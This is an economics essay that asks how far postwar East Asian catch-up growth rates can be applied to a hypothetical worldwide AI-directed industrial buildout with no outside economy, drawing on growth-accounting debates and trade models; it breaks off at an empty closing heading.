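# How far catch-up growth rates can be applied to a worldwide AI-directed industrial buildout with no outside economy

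## What is being compared, and why the outside economy matters

Catch-up growth is fast growth in a country that is well behind the richest ones and adopts techniques and equipment that already exist elsewhere. The best-known cases since the Second World War are Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and China, which all industrialized while buying machines, materials and know-how from a much larger world economy and selling goods back to it. The "outside economy" means everything beyond itself that an expanding economy can buy from, borrow from or sell to.

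Researchers who study the economic effects of artificial intelligence now compare this record with a hypothetical AI-directed buildout, a large expansion of factories, power, mines, robots and computers that AI systems would mainly plan and run. A worldwide buildout would have no outside economy, so it could use only what it made and would have nobody else to sell to. The catch-up growth rates may therefore be poor evidence about it, and how poor depends on how much of the growth in those four countries came from outside.

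### The catch-up record

A country behind the leaders can imitate, import or combine techniques that others have already invented, and so spend much less on research. The World Economic Forum's *Don't give up on China's growth* (2013) describes this as the latecomer's advantage. It cites the Growth Commission, a panel under the economist Michael Spence, which found thirteen economies that had grown by at least 7% a year for 25 years or longer since the war. The list in the Bretton Woods Project's *Everything old is new again* (2008) includes Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and China, as well as places as different as Botswana, Malta and Oman. Because the panel picked these economies for their fast growth, they are evidence of how fast a latecomer can grow, but not of the typical rate.

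| Economy | Period | GDP growth per year | Doubling time | Share of world output at start | Share at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 1950–73 | about 9.3% | 7.8 years | about 3% | about 8% |
| South Korea | 1960–90 | 8.6% | 8.4 years | about 0.4% | about 1.4% |
| Taiwan | 1953–90 | 8.7% | 8.3 years | about 0.2% | about 0.7% |
| China | 1980–2010 | about 10% | 7.3 years | 2–5% | 14–17% |

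The Korean and Taiwanese growth rates come from a table by the economists Kim and Lau in *Economic Growth in East Asia*. Both economies kept growing fast until about 1995. Kim and Lau give Japan only 6.7%, but their figure covers 1957–90, which includes the slower years after 1973. The higher Japanese rate covers only the boom and follows the historical accounts of Angus Maddison, an economist who reconstructed world output over long periods. China's 10% is the official rate, which Maddison thought too high. The world shares are rounded and calculated by valuing the same good at the same price in every country. China's shares are uncertain because, if it grew more slowly to the same endpoint, its economy must have been larger in 1980.

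In 1960 the rest of the world produced about 250 times as much as South Korea, and in 1950 about 30 times as much as Japan. Taiwan's output in 1951 was about $13 billion at 2021 prices, according to FRED's *Output-side Real GDP at Current Purchasing Power Parities for Taiwan*. The developed countries, which made most of the advanced machinery, remained a large part of the world economy. Macroscan's *A Long View of Global GDP Growth* (2008), using Maddison's figures, puts their share of world output at 57% in 1950, 51% in 1973 and 46% in 1998. By 2010, though, the rest of the world produced only five or six times as much as China, which makes the later part of China's boom the closest case in the table to an economy outgrowing its suppliers.

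All four also started far behind the richest economies. South Korea and Taiwan could draw on more than half a century of techniques developed abroad. China's GDP per head was about 2.6% of the American level in 1978 and still only 30% in 2023 (Fernández-Villaverde, Ohanian and Yao, 2026, *Neoclassical China*). Economists have long disputed how much of the growth came from better techniques and how much from more machines and workers.

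### The AI-directed buildout

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, gives the plainest account of the other case in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). He starts from an AI system that can do any job a person can do at a computer. He argues that such a system could also control machinery, since remote work already includes real-time control and spatial reasoning. A humanoid robot uses roughly the same parts as a car. If a robot costs $30,000 and replaces $30-an-hour labour around the clock, it pays for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. Robots would then work in mines, smelters and machine shops and on building sites, and some of their output would be more robots and factories.

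The buildout would differ from ordinary investment because its factories could also make the workers, so the numbers of machines and workers could grow together. Today, a country that doubles its machines without doubling its workers gets much less than double the output, an effect economists call diminishing returns to capital. Binder calculates that physical output could double about once a year, even with no new technology beyond the automation itself.

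The buildout would start small. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* finds that robot production, averaged across all types, currently doubles about every three years. High-precision reducers, a kind of gearbox, limit humanoid robot production to about 500,000 a year, about 30 times current output. In its early years, an AI-directed sector would therefore still have an outside economy in the existing factories, mines and shipping lines that people run.

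In a 2025 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked the economic forecasters Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu to imagine a city like Shenzhen in the desert, full of robot factories building more robot factories. Erdil thought a self-sustaining industrial system could be much smaller than the whole world economy but probably not as small as that, since the chip industry alone uses materials from all over the world.

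### How researchers use the comparison

Writers on AI and growth have used East Asia's catch-up growth both as a precedent and as a yardstick. In *The Great Inflection*, a 2023 debate, the economist Matt Clancy and Besiroglu disagree about whether AI could raise world growth to around 20% a year for a decade. Besiroglu points out that double-digit growth has happened many times in East Asia, and infers that nobody should dismiss a large acceleration out of hand. Clancy accepts that this raises the odds somewhat, but replies that no sudden influx of intelligence drove those booms. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, use East Asia as a yardstick. In a version of their model with several brakes on growth, the world economy still grows by 12% a year once AI has automated 40% of tasks, and they note that this matches the East Asian peaks.

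One input to the AI forecasts also comes from the catch-up record. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, define explosive growth as a year in which world output exceeds its previous maximum by at least 30%. In one of their models, saving about a fifth of output is enough for explosive growth if the hardware for an AI worker costs about $15,000. They call that saving rate plausible partly because Japan, China and Singapore have saved considerably more.

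Others use the record as a ceiling. On this view, the fastest-growing economies of the past 75 years could copy other people's inventions and buy from foreigners, yet their growth stayed near 10% a year, so 30% for the whole world looks fanciful. In a 2021 review of a report on explosive growth, the economist Benjamin Jones made a related argument based on all of economic history. Growth in the leading economies rose by about three percentage points after 1870, and nothing like a 30-point jump has ever occurred.

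Neither inference is safe as it stands. The precedent comes from single economies inside a larger one, and the world as a whole has never grown anywhere near 10% a year, so 12% growth for the world would be much more unusual than 12% for South Korea. But the ceiling depends on what limited growth in the four countries, which may not limit a robot economy. Erdil made this point when Patel asked whether China's boom was the same kind of growth he expects from AI. He answered that China accumulated capital and adopted new techniques on a huge scale without a comparable expansion of its labour force, whereas the AI workforce would expand along with the machines.

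### What the outside economy provides

An outside economy can provide five things:

- machines, which a latecomer can order before it is able to build them;
- know-how, in the form of licences, foreign engineers, blueprints and products to take apart;
- raw materials such as oil, ore and cotton, which the country may not have in the ground;
- finance, meaning loans, foreign investment and aid;
- buyers for more goods than people at home would want or could afford.

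It is tempting to estimate what each of these added to growth and then subtract all five. That would count some of them twice, because a country has to pay for its imports. Leaving aside interest and profits that cross the border, the accounts must satisfy

imports = exports + aid + net borrowing and foreign investment + reserves spent

where reserves are the government's holdings of gold and foreign money. Suppose a country imports goods worth 100 in a year, 60 of machines and 40 of oil and ore. It exports textiles worth 80, receives 5 in aid, borrows 12 and spends 3 from its reserves. Someone who lists machines (60), materials (40), finance (20) and buyers (80) as separate contributions arrives at 200. The country received only 100. The finance and the buyers were its means of paying for the machines and materials.

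Even 100 overstates what the country would lose if trade stopped, because it would keep its textile workers and their mills. Suppose the same people and equipment could have made 30 worth of machines and materials instead. Trade then turned 30 into 80, a gain of 50. The outside economy provided that 50 plus the 20 that the country did not have to pay for with exports that year, for a total of 70. This total depends on the 30, which is hard to know. It would have been very low for a country with no machine-tool industry and higher for Japan, which had built ships and aircraft before the war.

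This bookkeeping leaves out two contributions. A latecomer can copy know-how without paying for it, and that belongs in the total as a separate item. Buyers can also contribute more than their payments. *The World Bank's East Asian Miracle* (Birdsall, 2025) recounts that the World Bank, in its study of the East Asian boom, credited an "export push" with fostering technological learning. A large market also spreads the fixed cost of a factory or a new product over more sales. Anyone who adds foreign buyers as a separate contribution should count only such effects, not the export earnings that already paid for the machines.

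For the world as a whole, every term in the equation is zero, because one country's export is another's import and one country's borrowing is another's lending.

### Small open economies and closed ones

Economists call a country a small open economy if it trades freely and is too small for its purchases and sales to move world prices. South Korea in 1960 came close. It could buy more looms or sell more shirts without changing the world price of either.

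When a larger country trades more, it pushes down the prices of its exports and pushes up the prices of its imports. The terms of trade, the price of a country's exports divided by the price of its imports, measure this effect. If export prices fall by 10% while import prices rise by 10%, the terms of trade drop to 0.9/1.1, or about 0.82, and the same exports buy 18% less. The world shares in the table are a rough guide to which countries had to worry about this. It was hardly a concern for Taiwan as a buyer of materials or machines, but it plainly was for China by 2010.

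The world as a whole is a closed economy, so it must make all its own inputs and use all its own output. South Korea would have lacked whole industries if it had been closed in 1960, but the world has all of them and already contains the best techniques in use anywhere. However, it cannot buy from outside suppliers with spare capacity. Foreign makers can easily fill the extra orders when one small country doubles its purchases of machine tools. If every country did so at once, the makers would first have to expand their own capacity, which itself requires machine tools.

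The AI growth calculations do account for the lack of an outside economy. *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), the technical series behind Binder's article, sets exports to zero and estimates how fast American industry could grow if it had to make everything it used. Its second part leaves existing trade in place but requires all additional production to come from domestic capacity. It finds that growth in the early years is limited mainly by the small size of today's capital-goods industries, which make machines, equipment and structures. The catch-up growth that people cite as a precedent for these closed-economy forecasts took place in open economies.

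### GDP and physical output

The two cases are also usually measured in different units. Catch-up rates describe growth in real GDP, the total value of goods and services adjusted for inflation. Binder forecasts physical output in tonnes, kilowatt-hours and numbers of machines, and declines to convert it into GDP because full automation would drastically change the prices needed for the conversion.

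The gap between the two can be wide. GDP weights each product by its price, so a product that becomes abundant and cheap counts for less and less. Suppose machines make up 10% of spending and their output doubles in a year while all other output stays the same. GDP grows by about 10%. If the price of machines then falls by three quarters, they make up only about 5% of spending, and the next doubling adds about 5%. Jones gives two real examples. Farming fell from about half of American GDP to a couple of per cent, even though a single combine harvester in Illinois brought in 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours in 2018. The number of calculations a given amount of money buys has grown by more than 30% a year for decades, with no visible acceleration in the economy as a whole.

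Machinery's weight in GDP could also rise during a buildout, at least for a while, because investors would be bidding for machinery to make more machinery. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the machinery industry's share of output, measured at current prices, rises from 1.1% in today's United States to 17% in the fastest-growing mix. It is therefore unclear whether a yearly doubling of physical output would appear in the statistics as GDP growth of 100%, 30% or less. A fair comparison uses the same measure for catch-up growth and the buildout, either GDP or physical output such as steel and electricity.

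### The judgement to be made

Only part of the growth rates near 10% in Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and China could apply to a buildout with no outside economy. That part is the growth they would still have achieved if they had had to make their own machines, find their own materials, save all their own capital and use everything they produced. The reader has to judge how large it is, and whether a manufactured workforce would make up for the lost growth or more than make up for it. The record offers little direct evidence on the second question.

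## Splitting catch-up growth into workers, capital and efficiency

An economy can grow by adding workers, by adding machines and buildings, or by getting more out of the workers and machines it already has. Economists use a method called growth accounting to estimate how much each contributed. It is a useful first step in judging how much of the four countries' growth would have survived without an outside economy, because their workers and savings were mainly domestic, while many of their better techniques came from abroad.

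### The growth-accounting formula

The basic formula is

growth of output = capital's share × growth of capital + labour's share × growth of labour + growth of total factor productivity

Capital's share is the fraction of national income that goes to owners as profit, rent and interest. Labour's share is the fraction that goes to people for their work, and the two add up to one. These shares serve as weights because, in competitive markets, the income from a machine or a worker's labour roughly equals what it adds to output. Total factor productivity is the growth left after subtracting the contributions of capital, labour and skills. Economists usually interpret it as efficiency, but it also includes any errors in the other figures.

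Suppose output grows by 9% a year, capital by 12% and labour by 4%, and owners of capital receive 40% of income. Capital then contributes 0.4 × 12 = 4.8 points and labour 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 points, which leaves 1.8 points for efficiency, a fifth of the growth. If the owners' share were 30%, the same growth rates would leave 2.6 points for efficiency, because capital, which grew faster than labour, would have less weight.

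The formula also attributes to capital some growth that efficiency made possible. When better techniques raise output, a country that saves the same fraction of its income has more to invest. To attribute the growth from that extra capital to efficiency, economists rearrange the formula so that capital counts only to the extent that it grows faster than output. In the example, efficiency then contributes 1.8/0.6 = 3 points, capital (0.4/0.6) × (12 − 9) = 2 points and labour 4 points. Efficiency now explains a third of the 9 points of growth. This version better estimates how much growth a country would lose if its techniques stopped improving.

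### Young's accounts and Krugman's warning

The best-known accounts of East Asian growth are in Alwyn Young's *The Tyranny of Numbers* (1994). Young estimated the capital stock by adding up past investment in five kinds of asset, such as machinery and non-residential buildings, and subtracting wear. He counted workers from censuses, including unpublished tables, and weighted each group by its pay, so that a rise in schooling counted as more labour. For South Korea and Taiwan he left out farming, partly because land is hard to measure.

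Multiplying his growth rates by his income shares gives the following contributions, in percentage points a year.

| Economy | Period | Output growth | From capital | From labour | Total factor productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, without farming | 1966–90 | 10.4 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 1.6 |
| Taiwan, without farming | 1966–90 | 9.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| Hong Kong | 1966–91 | 7.3 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
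| Singapore | 1966–90 | 8.5 | 6.1 | 2.7 | −0.3 |

Young found that many European and Latin American economies had matched East Asia's efficiency growth over equally long periods. East Asia stood out for the growth of its inputs. Investment in South Korea rose from about 5% of GDP in the early 1950s to nearly 40% in 1991. Between 1966 and 1990, the share of its people in work rose from 27% to 36%, and the share of its workers with at least some secondary schooling rose from 27% to 75%.

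The figures are approximate. Taiwan's statisticians, unlike those in most countries, assume that government employees become more productive every year, and removing that assumption lowers Taiwan's 2.4% to 1.9%. Counting Taiwan's large conscript army as part of the workforce raises the 2.4% to 2.8%. Young's 1995 article of the same title reached the same broad conclusion. *Is Asia's High Growth Era Over?*, in The National Interest, quotes figures that differ from those in the table by a few tenths of a point.

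Paul Krugman, in *The Myth of Asia's Miracle* (1994), used Young's results to compare East Asia with the Soviet Union. Economists who studied Soviet growth around 1960 had found a huge mobilization of workers and capital with little gain in efficiency, and had predicted the slowdown that followed. Krugman expected East Asia to slow down too, because many of the changes behind its growth could happen only once. In Singapore, the employed share of the population nearly doubled, from 27% to 51%, and could not do so again. Investment rose from 11% of output to more than 40%, and could not plausibly rise to 70%.

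Krugman illustrates the problem with a country whose workforce is fixed and which invests a fifth of its output. At first, each worker has $10,000 of equipment and produces $10,000 a year. New equipment earns 40%, so the economy grows 8% a year. Once equipment per worker has doubled, the return has fallen to 25–30% and growth to 5–6%. He treats Japan as a different case because its efficiency grew quickly along with its inputs.

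### Hsieh's reply from wages and returns

Chang-Tai Hsieh (2002), in *What Explains the Industrial Revolution in East Asia?*, checked these accounts using prices instead of quantities. All income goes either to workers or to owners of capital. If an economy gets more from the same inputs, the pay for an hour's work or the return on a machine must therefore rise. This gives a second formula for the same thing:

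growth of total factor productivity = labour's share × growth of real wages + capital's share × growth of the real return on capital

In the earlier example, output grows by 9% a year, labour by 4% and capital by 12%. If the income shares are constant, wages must rise by about 9 − 4 = 5% a year and the return on capital must fall by about 3%. The formula then gives 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 3 = 1.8, the same as before. The two methods must agree if the data are consistent. If data on returns show that they actually held steady, the formula gives 3.0 instead, and something in the accounts must be wrong or missing.

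Hsieh found this kind of mismatch in Singapore, where his estimate of efficiency growth exceeded the conventional one by more than two points a year. His estimate for Taiwan was one point higher, while those for South Korea and Hong Kong hardly changed. Singapore's estimate changed most partly because owners of capital received about half of its income, against about 30% in South Korea and Taiwan, so a disagreement about returns has a larger effect there. The disagreement was also large. Fernald and Neiman (2010) calculate in *Growth Accounting with Misallocation* that Young's accounts imply that real returns fell by about 3% a year, whereas the market rates Hsieh used rose by 0.4%. Weighted by one half, this 3.4-point gap adds 1.7 points to efficiency growth. Most of the remaining difference comes from wage data.

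Young had already replied to an earlier version of this work in *Alternative Estimates of Productivity Growth in the NICs* (1998), arguing that Hsieh's own data, once corrected, gave results close to the conventional ones. Fernald and Neiman offer a way to reconcile Hsieh's and Young's results. Singapore's government gave cheap loans, land and tax breaks to foreign and state-linked firms, some of which also earned large monopoly profits. Market interest rates therefore do not show what capital cost those firms. Young's implied return counts everything left after paying workers, so it fell as monopoly profits shrank relative to output. After allowing for the subsidies and monopoly profits, Fernald and Neiman estimate that technology worsened by 1.3% a year in the favoured industries and improved by 1.5% a year in the rest of the economy. The average was −0.2%, very close to Young's figure.

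Even so, Singapore's Ministry of Trade and Industry (2010) found that the price method still gave a higher figure for efficiency growth than the quantity method for 1997–2009. Bakker (2023), in *Unveiling the Hidden Impact of Urban Land Rents on Total Factor Productivity*, argues that the usual formula puts too much weight on capital, because part of what it counts as capital income is rent on city land, whose supply does not grow. He assumes that land rents make up a quarter of Singapore's GDP, a share extrapolated from less crowded countries. On that assumption, efficiency growth in 1970–2019 was about 1.7% a year rather than −0.2%.

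*Growth accounting for a follower economy in a world of ideas* (Ho and Hoon, 2006) reaches an even more different result by modelling how foreign research spreads to a latecomer. It attributes 57.5% of Singapore's growth per worker in 1970–2002 to productivity. Nearly all of that came from better access to foreign ideas, through education, imported machinery and foreign investment.

The Singapore dispute matters less to this comparison than its prominence suggests, because the two main methods agree on South Korea and differ by about a point on Taiwan. Ho and Hoon's result is more troubling, because it suggests that much of the growth usually credited to capital may have depended on knowledge from abroad.

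### Surplus labour and the turning point

Much of the labour in Young's accounts came from farms. W. Arthur Lewis explained in *Economic Development with Unlimited Supplies of Labour* (1954) how such workers could keep an industrial boom going. In his model, so many people share the work on family farms that some of them, whom economists call surplus labour, could leave with hardly any loss of output. They live on a share of what the family produces, so a factory can hire them for a wage slightly above the value of that share.

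Suppose a factory worker earns 100 a year, uses machines that cost 500 and adds 200 to output after subtracting materials and wear on the machines. The owner makes 100, or 20% of the cost of the machines, and reinvests all of it. Next year the factories have 20% more machines and hire 20% more workers from the farms, still at a wage of 100. Because the wage has not risen, the profit rate is still 20%, and the factories can grow by 20% again.

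Profits also become a larger share of national income, which raises the national saving rate. Lewis thought the central problem of development was to explain how a country that had saved 4 or 5% of its income came to save 12 or 15%.

The process ends at what economists call the Lewis turning point. If the factories start with one million workers and the farms can spare five million more, growth of 20% a year uses up the reserve in about ten years. Employers then have to compete for workers. If the wage rises to 150, profit falls to 50 and the profit rate to 10%, so the factories can add machines only half as fast, and they have few new workers to run them. Wages can rise sooner if the growing towns push up the price of food. Lewis pointed out that owners could avoid this fall in profits by bringing in immigrants or by investing in countries that still had surplus labour, but neither is possible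 in a closed economy.

Growth accounts can record the move from farm to factory as either more labour or higher efficiency. In the example, each new factory job adds 200 to output, of which 100 is the return on the machines. In accounts that cover only the factories, the other 100 counts as the contribution of an additional worker. In accounts for the whole country, the number of workers doesn't change, so the 100 counts as higher efficiency. Young's figures for South Korea and Taiwan also leave out farming, which by his calculation lowers the growth of output per worker by 0.7 percentage points a year in South Korea and 0.6 in Taiwan.

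### Two accounts of China

Studies of China usually cover the whole economy, which is one reason they find more efficiency growth. In *China's Productivity Challenge*, Zhu (2024) estimates that efficiency grew by more than 4% a year between 1978 and 2007, faster than in South Korea or Taiwan during their booms. He rejects the common view that investment drove China's growth, and tests it by simulating 1990–2007, when GDP grew by 9.5% a year, with one cause of growth removed at a time.

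| Change in Zhu's simulation of 1990–2007 | GDP growth per year |
|---|---|
| None (actual growth) | 9.5% |
| Investment rate stays at its 1990 level | 8.5% |
| Investment rate and employment both stay at their 1990 levels | 7.9% |
| No growth in total factor productivity | 3.5% |

Total factor productivity grew by 4.5% a year in this period, but removing that growth lowers economic growth by 6 percentage points. The extra 1.5 points come from capital that China could accumulate only because rising efficiency had made it richer. Zhu's comparison somewhat understates the contribution of investment, because his first test removes only the rise in the investment rate and keeps the large amount that China was already investing.

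Zhu traces much of the efficiency growth to changes inside China. About 70% of the workforce farmed in the late 1970s. Rising farm productivity, and the movement of workers it allowed, added 1.5 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth between 1978 and 2007, mostly in the first decade. Between 2000 and 2005, fewer restrictions on migration within China added 1.1 points a year, and lower barriers to trade between provinces added 2. The sale or closure of weak state firms accounts for about a fifth of the efficiency growth between 1998 and 2007. None of these reforms needed an outside economy, though most of the gain from migration came from farmers who moved to coastal cities, where many jobs depended on exports. The other main source of efficiency growth Zhu identifies is the spread of techniques from richer countries, helped by foreign trade.

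*The Neoclassical Growth of China* (Fernández-Villaverde, Ohanian and Yao, 2023) uses a much simpler model. It has a single industry, so workers can't move from farms to factories, and it has no foreign trade or borrowing. Households save, firms invest, and efficiency rises towards a ceiling set at a fraction of the American level. The model describes the whole catch-up with three numbers: where efficiency starts, how high it can go and how fast it gets there. It closely tracks China's income per head from 1995 to 2019, which rose from 6.6% to 25% of the American level. With new settings for each country, it also fits Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore.

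Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues reproduce China's boom with a closed-economy model, but the model takes the gains in efficiency as given and measures them against the United States. It therefore still includes the outside economy as a stock of better techniques, which China can approach without paying for them. They do not say how the techniques arrived. Their model is good evidence that saving and investment respond as expected once efficiency rises, but it cannot show that efficiency would have risen as fast in isolation. It also implies that growth fades as the gap closes. They expect China's income per head to level off at a little over 40% of the American level, and its economy to be growing more slowly than America's by 2043.

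Measured efficiency growth also depends on the starting date. Krugman noted that China's efficiency gains look dramatic when measured from 1978, when market reforms began, but only modest when measured from 1964, before the Cultural Revolution. Part of the gain after 1978 was recovery from earlier damage, so it doesn't show how fast an undamaged economy can improve.

### What carries over

Krugman noted that the newly industrialized East Asian economies, even Singapore with its many foreign firms, financed the great majority of their investment from their own savings. The additional workers and their schooling were also domestic. Young attributes 8.8 of South Korea's 10.4 percentage points of growth to capital and labour, which might suggest that a country could lose all foreign techniques and still grow by nearly 9%.

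That is too generous. The rearranged formula counts the capital that efficiency made possible as part of efficiency's contribution. By that formula, South Korea would have lost about 2.4 points without any efficiency growth and Taiwan about 3.4. In Zhu's simulation, China would have lost 6. These figures overstate the loss because some of the efficiency gains were home-grown, but they also understate it because they rest on the assumption that a country could still turn its savings into machines. A farming country that saves part of its harvest needs either a trading partner or its own machine industry to turn the spare grain into looms.

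A worldwide AI-directed buildout would start with the machine industry but have no richer economy to copy, so its efficiency growth would have to come from new inventions or from spreading the best existing methods to more places. The strongest argument that it could still match catch-up rates concerns labour.

Surplus farm workers already exist and are already fed, so an employer does not have to pay to create them, but each can leave the farm only once. Robots have to be built before they can work, and they need materials, power and factory space. AI systems that do office work need no bodies, but every running copy needs computer hardware. However, factories can keep making robots and computers, so the supply of them does not run out as the supply of surplus farm workers does.

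Suppose that a robot replaces the worker who earned 100 in the Lewis example. It costs 250 to build, and power, repairs and eventual replacement cost 50 a year. The owner now earns 200 − 50 = 150 on an outlay of 500 + 250 = 750, again a 20% return. If the owner reinvests all of it, the factories grow as fast as they did with farm workers, and growth does not stop after ten years for lack of labour. If the robot costs twice as much to build and run, the owner earns 100 on 1,000 and the growth rate falls to 10%. The growth rate depends heavily on what a robot costs. Binder's robot, which pays for itself in about six weeks at present American wages, would be far cheaper relative to wages than either of these.

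Growth accountants would count the robots as capital. In a fully automated factory sector, nearly all income would go to capital, so 20% growth in capital would produce about 20% growth in output even if efficiency did not improve. By Krugman's standard, this would be growth from added inputs alone, which he expected to fade. Growth fades in his example because equipment accumulates while the number of workers stays fixed, but here the robots doing the work would increase along with the other equipment.

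It would still be partly true if some jobs needed people. If human workers continued to earn 20% of income and their number did not grow, 20% growth in capital would raise output by only 16%. Capital growth would then slow, because output would be growing more slowly than capital. People would become the scarce input, much as workers do after the Lewis turning point.

Land and mineral deposits could become scarce in the same way even with no people involved. In Bakker's figures, Singapore had 39 times as much capital in 2019 as in 1970 and 15 times as much labour, adjusted for skills. Under the usual formula, those increases would raise output to 27 times its 1970 level without any gain in efficiency, but to only 11 times once he allows for a fixed supply of land.

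## Estimating how much of the growth depended on trade

Growth accounts show how much capital a country added, but not why investment stayed profitable. In Krugman's example, growth fades as equipment accumulates because the country has no more workers to use it. A country that trades can respond by changing what it makes, and some economists think this kept investment profitable in East Asia. If so, catch-up growth rates could be a misleading guide to a closed world economy, even if they come from countries that funded all their investment from domestic savings.

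### Why returns to capital fall

The usual starting point is a production function, a formula for the output that a given amount of capital and labour can produce:

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

Here Y is output, K is capital, L is labour, A is efficiency and α is capital's share of income. The exponents add up to one, so doubling both capital and labour doubles output. Doubling capital alone multiplies output by only 2^α, which is 1.32 if α is 0.4. Output per machine then falls to 0.66 of its earlier level.

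The extra output from one more machine, which economists call the return to capital, is α × Y/K. Substituting the production function gives

return to capital = α × A × (K/L)^(α−1)

Because α is less than one, the exponent is negative, so the return falls when capital per worker rises, unless efficiency rises enough to offset it.

Growth slows by more than the return does, because part of each year's saving has to replace worn-out machines. Suppose a country with a fixed workforce saves 36% of its output, 6% of its capital wears out each year, and capital worth 100 produces 50 a year. Capital then grows by 0.36 × 50 − 6 = 12% a year. This rate falls to 5.9% once capital per worker has doubled and to 1.8% once it has quadrupled. Output grows at 0.4 times these rates, so its growth falls from 4.8% to 2.4% and then to 0.7%.

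### How a trading economy can keep its returns up

Ventura (1997) argues in *Growth and Interdependence* that trade helps explain how a few export-oriented East Asian economies grew at unprecedented rates. A small economy with access to world markets, he argues, can put new capital into industries that use a lot of it, instead of giving more machines to workers in its existing industries.

Suppose a country has 100 workers and can make two goods. A shirt worker uses one machine and makes shirts worth 20 a year. A steelworker uses five machines and makes steel worth 40 a year. The country is a small open economy, so the world market sets both prices. As the country adds machines, it must move workers from shirts to steel to keep all its workers and machines busy.

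| Machines | Shirt workers | Steelworkers | Value of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 75 | 25 | 2,500 |
| 240 | 65 | 35 | 2,700 |
| 280 | 55 | 45 | 2,900 |

Every 40 extra machines add 200 to output, or 5 per machine, and this return stays constant until the country has 500 machines and makes only steel. The wage also stays at 15 until then, because a shirt worker's output of 20 covers one wage and the return on one machine, and a steelworker's output of 40 covers one wage and the return on five. Beyond 500 machines, there are no workers to run any more, and returns fall in the usual way.

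The country ends up with more steel and fewer shirts than its people want, so it needs foreigners to buy the steel and supply the shirts at unchanged prices. The world as a whole cannot do this because it has no one else to trade with. If every country moved from shirts to steel, steel would become cheaper and shirts more expensive. Suppose the price of steel falls by 10% and the price of shirts rises by 10%. A steelworker's output is then worth 36 and a shirt worker's 22. The return on a machine falls from 5 to 3.5, and the wage rises from 15 to 18.5.

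Ventura (2005), in *A Global View of Economic Growth*, states the general result that when trade equalizes returns across countries, they depend on the world's capital stock and hardly at all on that of any small country. Under the production function, doubling a closed country's capital lowers its return by 34%. If a country open to trade has 0.4% of the world's capital and doubles its stock, world capital rises by 0.4% and the return falls by about 0.2%. For a country with 15% of the world's capital, the return falls by about 8%. By this reasoning, South Korea escaped diminishing returns almost completely, while China's investment had begun to lower returns worldwide by 2010.

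Returns need not fall in Ventura's closed world if a larger market makes production efficient enough, for example by supporting more specialized suppliers. With α at 0.4, however, this would require output to rise more than fivefold when the world's capital and labour both double.

### Whether East Asian returns held up

Ventura's mechanism works only if the fast-growing country and its partners can make the same range of goods. In the example, a country with 100 workers and 600 machines could not use all its machines even if it made only steel. In *Factor Accumulation without Diminishing Returns*, Debaere and Demiroglu checked whether Hong Kong, Singapore and South Korea were too different from their rich partners (the United States, Japan, Germany, Britain and Canada) to make the same range of goods. For 1965, 1977 and 1990, they compared the capital and labour in each country's manufacturing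 with the amounts each industry used across the whole group.

South Korean factories had about a fifth as much capital per worker as American ones in 1965 and nearly half as much in 1990. Even so, after adjusting for differences in productivity, Debaere and Demiroglu could not reject the hypothesis that all these countries could make the same goods. Their result shows only that the mechanism could have operated. The industry categories in their data are also broad enough to hide large differences in what each country made.

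Debaere and Demiroglu explain why the choice of partners matters. The rich countries made up more than half the world economy and were adding capital more slowly than the three exporters, so the group's total capital grew at a moderate rate. If the exporters had been able to share a range of goods only with one another, their rapid investment would have lowered returns for all of them. A worldwide buildout would have no large, slower-growing partner like the rich countries.

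Batista and Potin (2007), in *International Specialization and the Return to Capital*, estimated returns in the manufacturing industries of 44 countries between 1976 and 2000. They sorted industries by how much capital each used per worker, because the usual labels can cover very different products. In 1990, for example, the "transport equipment" industry made luxury cars and aircraft in Germany but often bicycles in Malaysia. Most of the countries accumulated capital, yet the return at any given level of capital per worker did not fall. In many of them, including the fast-growing East Asian economies, much of the shift towards capital-heavy production happened within existing industries, which is probably easier than starting new ones.

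This fits Ventura's account, but it does not show that the world can add capital without lowering returns. Batista and Potin measured the combined effect of changes in prices and techniques, so capital-heavy goods may have become cheaper as more countries made them, while better techniques offset the effect on returns.

Young's figures for South Korea fit the account less well. Capital contributed 4.4 percentage points a year to growth there between 1966 and 1990 and received about 30% of income, so the capital stock must have grown by almost 15% a year, while output grew by 10.4%. If the return on capital had stayed steady, capital's share of income would have nearly tripled over the period. A steady share implies that the return fell by about 4% a year. Hsieh's check using market returns barely changed the estimate of South Korea's efficiency growth, so it gives no reason to think the return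 stayed steady. Trade may have slowed the fall, but it probably did not prevent it.

### Faster growth and worse terms of trade

A further difficulty is that countries don't all sell identical products. If South Korean ships or televisions differ from everyone else's, South Korea has to cut their price to sell many more of them. *The World Income Distribution* (Acemoglu and Ventura, 2002) models a world in which this happens to every country. Capital is the only input in the model, so a country that didn't trade would have no diminishing returns. A trading country that accumulates capital faster than the rest sells more of its own products at lower prices, and so earns a lower return on its capital.

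Acemoglu and Ventura used data for 1965–85 to test whether growth worsens a country's terms of trade. Fast-growing countries did not have worse terms of trade than slow-growing ones, but some countries grow by developing better products, which raises their export prices and could hide the effect. Acemoglu and Ventura therefore isolated the growth that comes from a country starting out poor relative to its schooling and health, which they took to be growth from accumulation. Each extra percentage point of such growth went with a 0.6-point fall in the terms of trade.

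If that estimate held for a country growing four percentage points a year faster than the world for 20 years, each unit of its exports would buy about 38% less by the end. The loss to investors would be much smaller, because most of what a country produces and uses is not traded. With exports at 30% of output, the figure Acemoglu and Ventura use for a typical rich economy, their formula implies the return to investors falls by about 14%. South Korea could also avoid some of the fall by moving into new products.

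In Ventura's model, returns fall for the world as a whole but not for a small country. In Acemoglu and Ventura's, they fall for the fast-growing country but not for the world, because other countries benefit from its cheaper exports. The results differ because Ventura's model has a fixed supply of workers, while Acemoglu and Ventura's has no workers. An AI-directed buildout would resemble Acemoglu and Ventura's model if robots and computers could replace nearly all human labour.

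### What trade reform explains in South Korea

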